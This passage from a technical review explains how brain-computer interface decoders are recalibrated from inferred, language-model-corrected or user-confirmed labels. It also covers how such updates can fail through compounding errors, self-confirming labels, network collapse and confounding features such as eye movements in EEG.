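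Recalibration still took a little of T5's time. Each day he relaxed for 30 seconds so that the software could remove any bias that remained when he wasn't trying to move. The reported times also leave out the first minute with each decoder, when the bias was often strong, though a person using it at home would have to put up with that minute.

Wilson and colleagues used recordings from three days on which T11 wrote emails, browsed the web and read e-books. They labelled his movements with PRI-T or with retrospective target inference, trained a new linear decoder on the labels, and tested it on stored data from a task with known targets. With less than about 20 minutes of training data, PRI-T generally gave the better decoder. With more data, the PRI-T decoder came closer to one trained on known targets but didn't match it.

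The confidence weights, which had helped with T5's data, made the results worse for T11. Wilson and colleagues conclude that engineers should check this setting for each person or task. Scaling each inferred intention by the cursor's speed helped T11 a great deal but not T5. This gave little weight to moments when T11 was barely moving the cursor. PRI-T always assumes a target, even when someone is reading an email and not aiming at anything.

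The researchers chose T11's recorded sessions partly because he had reasonable control throughout. The test therefore shows that PRI-T can label ordinary computer use when the decoder works, but not that it could restore a failing decoder at home.

### Letting a language model correct the labels

In text, each letter or word makes some continuations more likely than others. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) use this to recalibrate a handwriting BCI with a method called CORP (Continual Online Recalibration with Pseudo-labels). The user attempts to write by hand, and a recurrent network turns the brain activity into probabilities for letters and punctuation marks.

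After each sentence, a simple language model that scores short sequences of words turns these probabilities into several candidate sentences. A larger model, GPT-2 XL, helps choose the best one. CORP then uses this sentence as the correct answer and retrains the network to produce it from the same brain activity. The training method needs only the text, so nobody has to work out when the user began each letter.

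Suppose the network decodes the user's brain activity as "I bought a cst". The language model changes the last word to "cat", and retraining teaches the network that the activity for the middle letter meant "a". If the user was trying to write "cot", the network has learned the wrong letter.

A neural network trained on only one sentence could fit it perfectly and forget everything else. CORP therefore mixes new sentences with older ones. It also adds random noise and artificial baseline shifts so that the network learns to tolerate them. Training stops once the error falls below a set level. In tests on stored data, training for longer eventually made the decoder worse because it began to fit the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.

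T5 tested CORP in 15 sessions over 403 days. In each session, he copied sentences from a screen, some with a fixed decoder and some with CORP. The word error rate averaged 26.5% with the fixed decoder and 6.2% with CORP. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. The network had been trained on 21 earlier sessions, then received no true labels for over a year. T5 noticed the difference and preferred the recalibrated system.

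Fan and colleagues later reran part of the experiment on stored data, using the same sentences for each method and better settings for CORP.

| Recalibration method | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
| Factor-analysis stabiliser | 23.0% |
| CORP | 3.7% |
| CORP with the true sentences as labels | 2.1% |

The gap between the last two rows is the performance lost by guessing what the user meant instead of knowing it. That loss is small compared with the loss from not updating the decoder at all. The stabiliser hardly helped, perhaps because handwriting involves more independent patterns of activity than moving a cursor.

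About ten sentences were enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. Each update took about 9 seconds, compared with 36 seconds to write a sentence. T5 waited for each update before continuing, though Fan and colleagues expect a finished product could run updates in the background.

The conditions were favourable in other ways too. The sentences came from a standard collection of published English, the kind of text language models predict well. A person's own messages contain more names, jokes and half-finished sentences. T5 also told the researchers when he had finished each sentence, and they stopped the decoder by hand, so the software didn't have to detect where sentences ended.

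### A smaller update for speech

CORP could take up to 200 training steps per sentence and had to store old recordings. In *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding*, Feghhi, Kaasyap and colleagues (2025) introduced DietCORP, a version that needs only one step per sentence and no stored data. They tested it on T12's recordings of attempted speech.

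The decoder is a transformer that predicts speech sounds, and a language model again supplies the pseudo-label. DietCORP makes 64 copies of the sentence's brain activity, adds noise and small baseline shifts to each, and hides random stretches that make up about half of the recording on average. It then trains the decoder to produce the same sentence from all 64. These copies serve the same purpose as CORP's old recordings, since the network can't fit all 64 by memorising one exact pattern.

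Only the first layer of the network, which receives the neural features, changes. Feghhi and colleagues reason that drift mainly changes the decoder's input, so the rest of the network can stay as it is. Fan and colleagues' results give this some support. Changing only the input layer gave much of CORP's benefit, with 7.0% of characters wrong, compared with 4.8% when the whole network could change.

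Feghhi and colleagues trained their decoder on T12's earlier days and tested it on later ones.

| Training and test days | Word error rate without updates | Word error rate with DietCORP |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 days, then the next 5 test days | Rises from 23.9% to 32.3% | 22.9% to 24.0% |
| First 12 days, then the next 8 test days | 30.8% to 64.9% | 27.0% to 30.5% |

Each update took 18 milliseconds on a graphics card. The updates kept accuracy from falling, but roughly one word in four was still wrong, too many for comfortable conversation. About a quarter of the words in the pseudo-labels were therefore wrong, but learning from them still worked better than not updating. Feghhi and colleagues used recordings from one person saying prompted sentences, so we don't know how DietCORP would affect a live conversation or how it would perform over many months.

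ALIGN, the speech method from the previous section, does not use pseudo-labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could improve if its training took the language model into account.

### Sentences that the user has confirmed

T15's home system prompts him to confirm whether it decoded a sentence correctly. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version. On the first day, after 30 minutes of prompted speech, the decoder got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and the decoder reached 90.2% accuracy with another 1.4 hours of training data. More than eight months after surgery, accuracy on prompted sentences was 97.5%.

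By then T15 had used the system for 248 hours of conversation. After each sentence, he could mark the sentence as right or wrong by looking at an on-screen button. But a researcher still had to connect the equipment and start the software.

The later system, which Card and colleagues described in 2026, no longer needs a researcher. T15's care partners connect it in about 20 minutes, and he can then use it for up to 19 hours without their help. He can fix mistakes in each sentence before rating it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers asked him to be strict, so "cat" for "cats" counts as an error.

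The software learns from his ratings in the background. Once it has five or six new sentences, it makes a set of adjustments for that day. Each new sentence has a 67% chance of going into the training data, and the software saves the rest for testing. It trains on a mixture of sentences from the current day and three earlier days, and adopts the new version only if it does better on the test sentences. Separately, the researchers retrain the whole network on all the labelled data so far, which takes a day or more.

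In 19 months at home, T15 communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute.

| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he fixed it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

These figures look worse than the 99.2% of words that the newest decoder got right in a prompted test, partly because one wrong word is enough to spoil a sentence. T15 also often ran several sentences together, once producing 215 words in a row without an error. Still, Card and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy wasn't consistently as high in conversation as in prompted tests.

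The decoder also had to adapt to a change in how T15 spoke. At first he attempted to speak aloud. He later switched to moving his face without making a sound, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words per minute. In prompted tests, the decoder got 96.5% of words right when he spoke silently, compared with over 99% when he attempted to speak aloud.

The background updates' contribution to these results is hard to judge because the updates ran throughout and T15's signals were unusually steady. On three of his four arrays, the pattern of activity during speech still had a similarity above 0.6 after 18 months (1 means identical). The best clue is an analysis of stored data in the 2024 paper by Card and colleagues, in which the decoder stayed accurate for at least 20 days without new training data and for several months with continuous updates.

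The cursor decoder in the same system learns only from its daily calibration, not from ordinary use. Calibration took T15 an average of 17 minutes a day with the linear decoder and 9 minutes with the recurrent network, which let him steer within the first minute. The recurrent network's weights stay fixed during calibration, which only updates the averages and spreads of the features and trains a separate decoder for clicks.

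### Which labels deserve the most trust?

A label is more trustworthy if the user has given direct evidence of what they meant. That suggests ranking the sources of labels as follows, from most to least reliable.

| Source of the label | How it can be wrong | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| A prompted task | The user gets distracted or attempts something else | Time away from what they wanted to do |
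| The user's confirmation | They press the wrong button or miss an error | A rating after each sentence, and more effort to fix mistakes |
| Inference from the task | They select the wrong thing, or aren't aiming at anything | Almost nothing, if control is good enough to reach targets |
| Correction by a language model | They meant something unusual | Almost nothing, until it changes what they meant |
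| The decoder's raw output | Any decoding error becomes a label | Nothing at first |

Prompted labels come first because the software has the right answer in advance, but they cover only what users are prompted to do. Until day 621, T15's cursor task used eight targets, all the same size and distance from the centre. The researchers then made the targets smaller and varied their positions to get movements more like those of ordinary computer use.

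Confirmed sentences come from real conversation, so they don't have this problem, but they mean the decoder mostly learns from sentences it already gets right. Long sentences are more likely to contain an error, so they tend to drop out of the training data unless the user repairs them. T15 repaired 23,566 sentences, changing about 1.3 words in each. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating less than 1% of the time, though the researchers had no way to check.

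Confirmation also reduces the user's privacy, because the system has to store their brain activity and words to learn from them. T15 can turn on a privacy mode that saves nothing, but the decoder then can't learn from those conversations.

The order of the next two sources is a judgement, since nobody has compared them on the same task. Target inference ranks higher because the user adds information by steering the cursor to a particular place. A language model supplies general patterns of English but no new evidence of what this person wanted to say, and it can produce a fluent sentence even when the neural evidence is weak. The order could be reversed in some cases, for example if a user with poor cursor control is trying to hit tiny buttons but writes very predictable sentences.

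Raw output comes last because nothing outside the decoder corrects it. When Fan and colleagues removed the language model from CORP and retrained the network on its own uncorrected letters, 19.2% of characters were wrong instead of 4.8%.

Some methods use raw output more cautiously. *A Robust Multi-Scale Framework with Test-Time Adaptation for sEEG-Based Speech Decoding* (2025) works with recordings from thin electrodes deep in the brain. It adjusts the decoder to reduce the entropy of its predictions, which is a measure of their uncertainty:

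H = −Σ p ln p

Each p is the probability that the decoder gives to one possible answer. If it gives 60% to "yes" and 40% to "no", H is 0.67. Moving to 90% and 10% lowers H to 0.33, but so does moving to 10% and 90%. Lowering H therefore makes the decoder more confident, whether or not its answer is right. To limit the damage, the method changes only the layers that rescale the signals inside the network.

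All the sources below a prompted task depend on a decoder that already works reasonably well. If the cursor can't reach a button, there is no selection to learn from, and a user who gets only nonsense has no correct sentences to confirm. The remedy is a prompted calibration, which the user needs a way to start. T15 opens his calibration menu by looking at it, and a care partner can use a mouse if the eye tracker fails too. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* proposes that the user start the calibration with a simple decoder that stays reliable for months, in order to recalibrate a more capable but less stable one.

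## When does updating a decoder make it worse?

An update replaces a decoder that partly works with one that may not work. Small errors can build up over many updates, and a decoder trained on a wrong label can keep repeating it. A correction can also cancel movements that the user intended. Even with good data, a decoder can follow noise if it changes too quickly or fall behind the drift in brain signals if it changes too slowly.

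### Small errors add up

PRI-T, ADAN and the factor-analysis stabiliser all failed on T5's recordings once the tuning had rotated by about 90 degrees. Wilson and colleagues reasoned that daily updates might avoid this, because each update would only need to correct for one day of drift. But each day's decoder then depends on the previous day's, so errors can carry over from one update to the next.

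To test this over two months without taking up a participant's time, they simulated the user. The simulated tuning drifted at the rate they had estimated from T5. The simulated user steered towards targets, seeing the cursor with a 200-millisecond delay. After 400 seconds, the software updated the decoder.

The table gives the average time to reach a target on day 60. In the middle column, the software started from the first day's decoder and tried to correct for all the change since then in one step. In the last column, it updated the previous day's decoder, a method the researchers call chaining.

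| Method | Starting from the first day | Chained day by day |
|---|---|---|
| Factor-analysis stabiliser | 8.58 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| Retrospective target inference | 8.37 seconds | 1.78 seconds |
| PRI-T | 7.91 seconds | 1.50 seconds |

With fixed decoder weights, the user took 9.57 seconds per target, close to the 10-second limit. With supervised recalibration every day, the user took 1.54 seconds, so chained PRI-T did as well as a method that was given every target. Chaining also helped the stabiliser, but in some of its sessions the user had practically no control.

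The chained stabiliser aligns day 60 with the first day by combining all the daily rotations, so it also combines their errors. Suppose each rotation is off by a random angle, typically 5 degrees. The errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of days. After 60 days, the total is typically 5 × √60, or about 39 degrees, and after a year it is about 96 degrees. Each new alignment compares today's activity only with yesterday's, so it can't reveal errors in earlier alignments.

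Wilson and colleagues checked this explanation by letting the stabiliser run until the decoder was at least 70 degrees away from the simulated tuning. They then tested several methods for five more days, with varying amounts of data. With a lot of data, the stabiliser stopped adding new errors but did not remove the old ones. PRI-T and retrospective target inference brought the error far below where it had started.

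They could do so because the user was correcting the cursor. Suppose the decoder rotates every movement by 60 degrees. The cursor sets off in the wrong direction, but the user keeps steering and eventually reaches the target. The cursor's final position therefore shows the right target, even though most of the decoded movements were wrong. When the software labels the whole path with the direction to that target, the labels no longer contain the 60-degree error.

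T5's recordings contain no such corrections to the decoders under test, which is why target inference couldn't cope with large errors there.

The simulation favoured PRI-T in some ways. The simulated user always aimed straight at a target, as PRI-T assumes. The researchers also kept the amount of drift similar from day to day, because they expect this from future implants with more channels. Nobody ran the chained stabiliser with T5, but NoMAD also did worse on monkey recordings when Karpowicz and colleagues chained its alignments.

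### How a wrong label confirms itself

Suppose a screen has eight targets in a circle, 45 degrees apart. After each movement, the software assumes the user wanted the target nearest to the decoded direction, then retrains the decoder on that label. There is no noise, and the user doesn't correct the cursor.

If the decoder is off by 20 degrees, its output is still closest to the right target, because the neighbouring target is 25 degrees away. Every label is correct, and retraining removes the error. If the decoder is off by 25 degrees, the neighbouring target is only 20 degrees away, so every label is wrong and retraining increases the error to 45 degrees.

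The new decoder points exactly at a target every time. Its output matches its labels exactly, so further updates change nothing, and any confidence measure based on that match is at its maximum. Distribution alignment can produce the same 45-degree error when movements are symmetrical.

Noise makes the boundary less sharp. Suppose the decoded directions scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. With an average error of 20 degrees, about 40% of the labels go to the wrong neighbour. If the update follows the average label, it reduces the error only to about 18 degrees. The decoder still recovers, but it takes several updates.

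A user who could see the cursor would break this loop by steering to the right target and selecting it.

In some applications the user can't correct anything. Yao, Geirnaert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Solutions for Mitigating Initialization Bias in Unsupervised Self-Adaptive Auditory Attention Decoding*, use EEG to work out which of two speakers a person is listening to. A hearing aid could then make that speaker louder. The decoder they set out to improve begins with no labels at all:

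1. The software divides the recording into one-minute segments and picks one of the two speakers for each at random.
2. It trains a decoder to match the EEG to the chosen speaker's voice.
3. It relabels each segment with the speaker whose voice now matches better, and repeats from step 2 until the labels stop changing.

This can work even when the first labels are random, because a decoder trained on them can still do better than chance, which gives the next round better labels. But some of the initial mistakes persist. If the software labels a segment with the wrong speaker, the decoder partly fits the details of that segment and is then more likely to give it the same wrong label again.

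An earlier team solved this by labelling each segment with a decoder trained on all the others, which took about 30 times as much computing with 45 minutes of data. Yao and colleagues used less computing by training the first decoder on the sum of both voices, so that no segment starts out with a wrong label. In recordings from 16 people with normal hearing, this worked best of their three solutions when there were only 5 to 15 minutes of data, and it took no longer than the original method.

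### When speech labels get too poor

Speech decoders can fail in the same way. DietCORP, which learns from sentences corrected by a language model, performed well in its original tests. Zhang and colleagues tested it under harder conditions, starting the updates long after the last labelled session. For T15, they trained decoders on only five sessions and began updating 71 days later. The table shows the share of words the decoders got wrong while DietCORP was running.

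| Days since the last labelled session | Standard recurrent decoder | ALIGN decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 51% | 45% |
| 84 | 87% | 66% |
| 86 | 99% | 72% |

Some of this increase would have happened without updates, because the signals kept drifting. But drift alone probably doesn't explain an increase from 51% to 99% in 15 days, especially in someone whose signals were unusually steady. Zhang and colleagues think that the language model's corrections became systematically wrong and that the errors then compounded.

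In T12's recordings, whether updating made a decoder worse seemed to depend on how accurate the decoder was at the start. When the updates began late, a standard transformer got 56% of words wrong in the first test session and more than 90% in every later one. With the same updates, ALIGN got between 29% and 33% wrong throughout. In these tests, accuracy was stable when about 30% of words were wrong in the first session and got worse when 45% or more were wrong, but there are too few cases to establish a general limit.

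Poor labels are also hard to notice in text because the language model makes them fluent. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that when a system decodes words or meanings instead of sounds, knowledge about language can outweigh the neural evidence.

One precaution is to learn only from labels that pass a second check. *CFSPMNet* (2026) describes a decoder that does this for people recovering from a stroke, using EEG recorded while they imagine movements. Rehabilitation systems give patients feedback on these attempts, so a decoder that learns from wrong labels may reinforce the wrong feedback. The paper also notes that a stroke can change brain activity so much that even a confident prediction is wrong. The decoder therefore accepts a label only if the activity also fits both the pattern people share for that movement and the patient's own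 pattern.

If the patient's activity has drifted a long way, correct labels may also fail this check, so the decoder learns least during the periods when it needs to change more than usual.

Prompted sentences avoid the loop altogether. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* mentions a participant, T16, whose inner-speech decoder learned from each prompted sentence after decoding it.

### When a correction cancels the user's command

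Subtracting a running mean removes baseline shifts without labels, but it also removes intended movement when the user pushes in one direction for a long time.

Suppose the running mean has a time constant of 60 seconds, which means that it covers 63% of the distance to a new level in one minute. The user pushes right at full effort for that minute, perhaps to scroll across a very wide spreadsheet, then relaxes. After *t* seconds of pushing, the running mean has absorbed this share of the command:

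1 − e^(−t/60)

| Moment | What the user intends | What the cursor does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Right at speed 1 | Right at 1.00 |
| After 30 seconds | Right at speed 1 | Right at 0.61 |
| After 60 seconds | Right at speed 1 | Right at 0.37 |
| Just after relaxing | Nothing | Left at 0.63 |
| 60 seconds after relaxing | Nothing | Left at 0.23 |

If the user relaxes completely, the error fades. But a user who sees the cursor moving left will probably push right to stop it. Holding it still takes a constant push of 0.63, which is the current value of the running mean. The mean then stops changing, so the error remains as long as the user keeps the cursor still.

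A slower running mean reduces this problem but takes longer to correct real drift. With a time constant of ten minutes, it absorbs less than 10% of a one-minute push, but it needs about seven minutes to remove half of a real baseline shift, while the faster version needs 42 seconds. The choice of time constant depends on how the person uses the cursor. Wilson and colleagues measured the average and spread of each feature over only the past 12 seconds in their analysis of T11's noisy recordings. A window that short is safe if the user keeps changing direction.

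A rest period like T5's daily 30 seconds avoids the problem, because the user's intended velocity is then zero.

The closest measurements of this problem come from EEG. In *SPDIM*, Li, Kawanabe and Kobler (2024) studied recentring, which shifts each new recording so that its average matches that of the training data. They proved that, under their model of EEG, recentring can correct certain signal changes only if the person produces each type of activity in the same proportions as before.

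Suppose, for example, that imagined movements of the right hand give a feature value of +1 and those of the left hand give −1, and the decoder puts the boundary at 0. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0. If right-hand movements become five times as common as left-hand ones, the average rises to 0.67, and recentring subtracts this from every value. Right-hand movements then sit at +0.33, much closer to the boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the decoder now misclassifies 25% of right-hand movements, up from 2%, although the brain activity for each hand hasn't changed.

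Li and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind in sleep recordings. Someone who sleeps badly spends more of the night awake, so their average EEG differs from a good sleeper's. Recentring lowered sleep-staging accuracy from 66.3% to 64.9% among 394 patients but raised it from 68.3% to 70.1% among 32 healthy people, so the benefit can also outweigh the harm.

Their own method recentres the data, then learns one further correction to undo any excess recentring. This raised average accuracy to 69.9% for the patients and 73.5% for the healthy group, but also made results more variable. They acknowledge that noise and outliers can make the method learn a correction that moves the data in the wrong direction.

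### How fast should a decoder change?

Even a correct label gives only a noisy indication of what the decoder's weights should be. Averaging over many labels reduces the noise, but the older labels describe brain activity that has since changed.

A decoder with a single weight *w* shows the trade-off. At each step, drift changes the ideal weight by a small random amount with variance *q*. The software gets a measurement *y* of the ideal weight, with noise of variance σ², and moves its own weight part of the way towards it:

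w ← w + η(y − w)

The number η is the step size, also called the learning rate. An update shrinks the old error by a factor of 1 − η but adds a fraction η of the measurement noise. Drift then adds a little more error. These contributions are independent, so their variances add. Once the average squared error *V* has settled, it is the same before and after each step:

V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ² + q

Solving this for *V* and assuming that η is small gives

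V ≈ ησ²/2 + q/(2η)

The noise term, ησ²/2, grows with the step size, while the drift term, q/(2η), shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √q/σ. The table uses σ² = 1 and compares slow drift (q = 0.0001) with drift whose variance is 100 times larger.

| Step size η | Error with slow drift | Error with fast drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
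| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

When brain signals drift slowly, a step size of 0.01 is best, and a step size ten times larger or smaller makes the error about five times as large. When they drift quickly, the best step size is 0.1. If an engineer chose 0.01 after a month of slow drift, the decoder would fall far behind the signals when an electrode array suddenly moved.

Steady drift in one direction is harder to follow than random drift. If the ideal weight rises by 0.01 at every step, a decoder with a step size of 0.01 lags behind it by 1, which adds 1 to the squared error. Random changes of the same typical size add only 0.005, because many of them cancel out.

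Mathematicians have found the same trade-off in much more general problems. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) gives an upper limit on the error that is again the sum of a noise term and a drift term, and no step size η can make that sum arbitrarily small. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) reaches a similar result for another class of problems. In both papers, the drift term shrinks as 1/η² instead of 1/η because the results must also cover drift that continues in one direction.

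Engineers have mostly chosen the step size for neural decoders by trial and error. Hsieh and Shanechi (2018), in *Optimizing the learning rate for adaptive estimation of neural encoding models*, derived formulas for calculating it in advance. The engineer sets a limit on either error or learning time, and the formulas give the step size that minimizes the other. In their simulations of a BCI user, large step sizes made the decoder inaccurate, while small ones made it slower to become accurate.

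Hsieh and Shanechi treated the ideal weights as fixed, because learning takes minutes and drift takes days. Their formulas therefore fit the start of a session better than months of continuous updating. They also assumed that the intended movement is known or can be inferred during training. Pseudo-labels add noise, so they require a smaller step size. Pseudo-labels can also be wrong in a consistent direction, as in the example with eight targets, and changing the step size cannot remove that error.

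### Collapse in deep networks

A network that adapts by lowering the entropy of its predictions can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, without learning anything, by giving the same answer every time with 100% confidence. Li and colleagues warn that minimising entropy alone can put all of the data into one class, a failure researchers call collapse.

The usual precaution is to reward variety as well. The software averages the network's predictions over a batch of data and rewards the network when that average is spread across the possible answers. A network that always predicts "left" scores badly, while one that confidently predicts "left" half the time and "right" the other half scores well. *EEG-Fusion* (2026) combines this with limits on which parts of the network can change. But because the reward favours equal use of all the answers, it pushes the network towards changing some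 correct answers if someone really does want "left" nine times out of ten.

Many of these methods come from image recognition, and good results with images don't guarantee good results with brain signals. Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, tested three of them on large networks pretrained on EEG:

- **Tent** minimises entropy and changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it.
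- **SHOT** combines entropy minimisation with a reward for variety and with pseudo-labels. It changes the part of the network that extracts features and leaves the final classifier fixed.
- **T3A** leaves the trained weights alone. It collects confident examples of each class and compares new data with their average.

The tasks included detecting seizures and identifying sleep stages. Tent and SHOT often lowered accuracy, sometimes by a lot. T3A was much steadier, and at best it raised seizure detection accuracy by 18.9 percentage points. But all three made results worse on a dataset for detecting abnormal EEG.

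The hardest test used recordings from electrodes in the ear, which were absent from all the networks' pretraining data. The table shows the change in accuracy at identifying sleep stages, in percentage points, compared with no adaptation.

| Pretrained network | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | −6.4 | −6.5 | +4.8 |
| TFM-Tokenizer | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| REVE-Base | −3.2 | −1.8 | +3.7 |
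| REVE-Large | −1.8 | −6.8 | +2.2 |

SHOT rewards varied predictions and Tent changes only a few layers, but both can reduce performance, so neither feature is enough to make an update safe. Lee and colleagues suspect that both methods disturb what the networks learned in pretraining, but they did not test this. They studied changes between people, tasks and devices, so their results don't show how these methods handle drift in one person's brain signals over time.

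Other researchers have had better results from minimising entropy. *NeuroTTT* (2025) reports that this sometimes worked even better than the paper's other way of adapting to new data, especially when the network was used on a new person. The method relies on confident predictions usually being right, so it probably works best when the network is already fairly accurate on the new data.

### Forgetting and losing the ability to learn

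A network uses the same weights for many tasks, so training it on one can make it worse at others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If a user spends a week writing short messages to their family and the decoder updates after each one, the decoder may get better at those sentences but worse at the vocabulary they need for work.

One way to limit forgetting is to update only a small part of the network. *A Robust Multi-Scale Framework with Test-Time Adaptation for sEEG-Based Speech Decoding* updates only the normalisation layers for this reason. On the sleep recordings, Li and colleagues compared their single correction with updates to larger parts of the network, using the same training objective throughout. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower than with the single correction when they updated the whole final classifier, and 27.1 points lower when they updated all the weights. They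 attribute such losses to overfitting, but the test didn't measure how much of the loss was forgetting.

Larger updates sometimes work better. CORP made fewer errors on T5's handwriting when the whole network could change, probably because it used corrected labels and kept training on old sentences.

Training for a long time on changing data can also make a network worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and have seen it in networks that learn long series of image-recognition tasks. Some of the network's units stop responding to any input, and some weights grow so large that ordinary updates barely change the output. The network may still do well on familiar data, so the problem becomes obvious only when it fails to adapt to new data.

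This risk is plausible for neural decoders, but there is little direct evidence so far. T5's handwriting decoder was still learning usefully after 403 days, but it had updated in only 15 sessions. A home system that updates after every few sentences would make far more updates in the same time. PRI-T avoids the problem for T5's linear decoder by fitting all the weights from scratch at each update. Engineers can also retrain a deep network from random weights on stored data, but this takes much longer than a small update and requires them to keep the user's recordings.

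## How does a decoder come to rely on the wrong features?

Training gives weight to any signal that predicts the labels. That signal may come from neurons that help plan a movement, but it may also come from an eye movement or a slow change in the recording. A decoder that relies on eye movements or recording changes can score well after every update and then fail when the user does something new.

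A suboptimal feature is one that predicts intention in the data at hand but is less informative, less stable or less under the user's control than another available feature. It doesn't have to be an artefact. For example, threshold crossings, the rough spike counts that many intracortical decoders use, may be less informative than other features of the same recording. Haghi, Aflalo and colleagues, in *Enhanced control of a brain–computer interface by tetraplegic participants*, trained a small neural network to compute features from the raw voltage. In three people with implants, these features gave better cursor control than threshold crossings. One participant, JJ, compared the two without knowing which was which and preferred the learned features every time, though his arrays had deteriorated by then, so threshold crossings were at their weakest.

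### A lower error from a worse feature

Suppose a user looks at each target while trying to move a cursor towards it. The intended velocity s has a variance of 1, and the decoder receives two features:

neural feature = s + noise with variance 1

eye feature = s + noise with variance 0.25

Least squares weights each feature in proportion to 1 divided by its noise variance, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 4. The decoder's output is

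(1/6) × neural feature + (4/6) × eye feature

If the intended velocity rises by 1, the output rises by 5/6. When the user reads a caption in one corner while steering the cursor elsewhere, the eye feature no longer follows the intended velocity, so the output rises by only 1/6. The gain is a fifth of what it was, and the cursor also moves whenever the eyes do.

| Decoder | R² while the eyes follow the intention | R² once the eyes move independently |
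|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Neural feature only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The decoder with both features has lower training error. It would also do better on other minutes of the same session, because the user was still looking at the targets. Its weakness appears only in data where the user looks somewhere other than the intended target.

### Eyes and muscles in EEG

Much the same thing has happened in attempts to decode handwriting from EEG. In one experiment, people wrote the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" on a tablet, each in its own box, and a decoder identified 94% of them. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data using only the component of the signal that represented horizontal eye movement, and could still identify 85.6% of the characters. The decoder also failed to recognise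 the letter L when it was written in a different box, so it had mostly learned where people were looking.

In another dataset, covering all 26 letters, the reported accuracy was around 45%. Ravishankar and colleagues got about 24%, compared with 3.8% for guessing, using only five electrodes that eye and shoulder movements often contaminate. Artefacts may not explain all of the 24%, because those electrodes may also pick up some brain activity. Visual responses could have helped too, since each letter appeared on the screen just before people traced it.

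For their own recordings, they had four people write letters in mixed order while looking at a fixed cross, unable to see the pen. The best decoder distinguished four letters with 41.3% accuracy when it was given the start time of each movement and 32.4% when it wasn't, where chance was 25%. A decoder for someone who can't move would have to work without a visible start to the movement. The tasks are too different to compare these figures directly with the earlier ones.

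Cleaning the data afterwards may not solve the problem. Ravishankar and colleagues argue that classifiers will almost always find what remains of a confounding signal. *Human-AI Teaming Using Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that fast signals from a presumed blink and eye movement remained in a widely used dataset of imagined movements after a filter removed everything below 4 Hz. Cleaning methods are usually scored by how closely the cleaned signal matches a clean reference, but *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) points out that two methods with similar scores can fail differently, one by leaving in more of the artefact and the other by removing more of the brain's signal.

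### The block-design dispute

A decoder can also learn *when* a piece of EEG was recorded. Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at with 82.9% accuracy, where chance is 2.5%. They used a block design, in which their six participants saw 50 images of one kind in a row, half a second each, then a blank screen for 10 seconds, then 50 images of the next kind. The researchers trained the network on some images from each block and tested it on others from the same block.

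EEG drifts slowly, so signals from the same 25-second block resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. In *Training on the test set?* (2018), Li, Johansen and colleagues reran the released code, recorded new data from one person, and argued that the network had learned to recognise the blocks.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original data and code | About 93% |
| Original data without the slow frequencies | About 32% |
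| Original data, tested on a person absent from training | Chance |
| New data with the images in random order | Chance |
| The same new data, with an arbitrary label for each block | Nearly perfect |

A single millisecond of the original EEG was also enough for about 93% accuracy, which is hard to explain if the network relied on how the brain's response to an image changed over time. Chance accuracy on a new person is weaker evidence, because EEG differs a great deal between people anyway. The published version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, adds a cleaner test that uses training and test sessions from the same person. Accuracy fell to chance when the two sessions showed the blocks in different orders.

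Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated the original result, and reported about 50% accuracy after proper filtering, but denied that drift explained the rest. They argued that if it did, a classifier should match the EEG recorded during each blank screen to a neighbouring block, but it did so only slightly better than chance. They attributed Li and colleagues' results to sessions that ran for more than 23 minutes without breaks, compared with about four minutes in the original experiment. In their own random-order recordings, arbitrary block labels gave accuracy only slightly above chance.

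The blank-screen result is evidence against a large effect of drift. But the 50% accuracy came from training and test images in the same blocks, so it can't show how much of the remaining accuracy depended on the objects. Li and colleagues tested this directly by changing the order of the blocks and found no accuracy above chance, though only in one person.

Later experiments mostly support the critics. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues put EEG caps on ten watermelons and labelled the recordings as if the melons had been looking at blocks of images. A simple network identified the 40 image classes with 88.8% accuracy. This shows that recordings with no brain activity can produce a score that high, although it can't show how much drift there was in Spampinato's data.

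Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2021) had already tested how accurately images can be classified without the confound in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. They showed one man 40,000 images in random order over ten sessions. The best of eight classifiers reached 7.0% accuracy, above the 2.5% expected by chance but far below 82.9%. Their conclusion applies to single responses and to the methods standard at the time.

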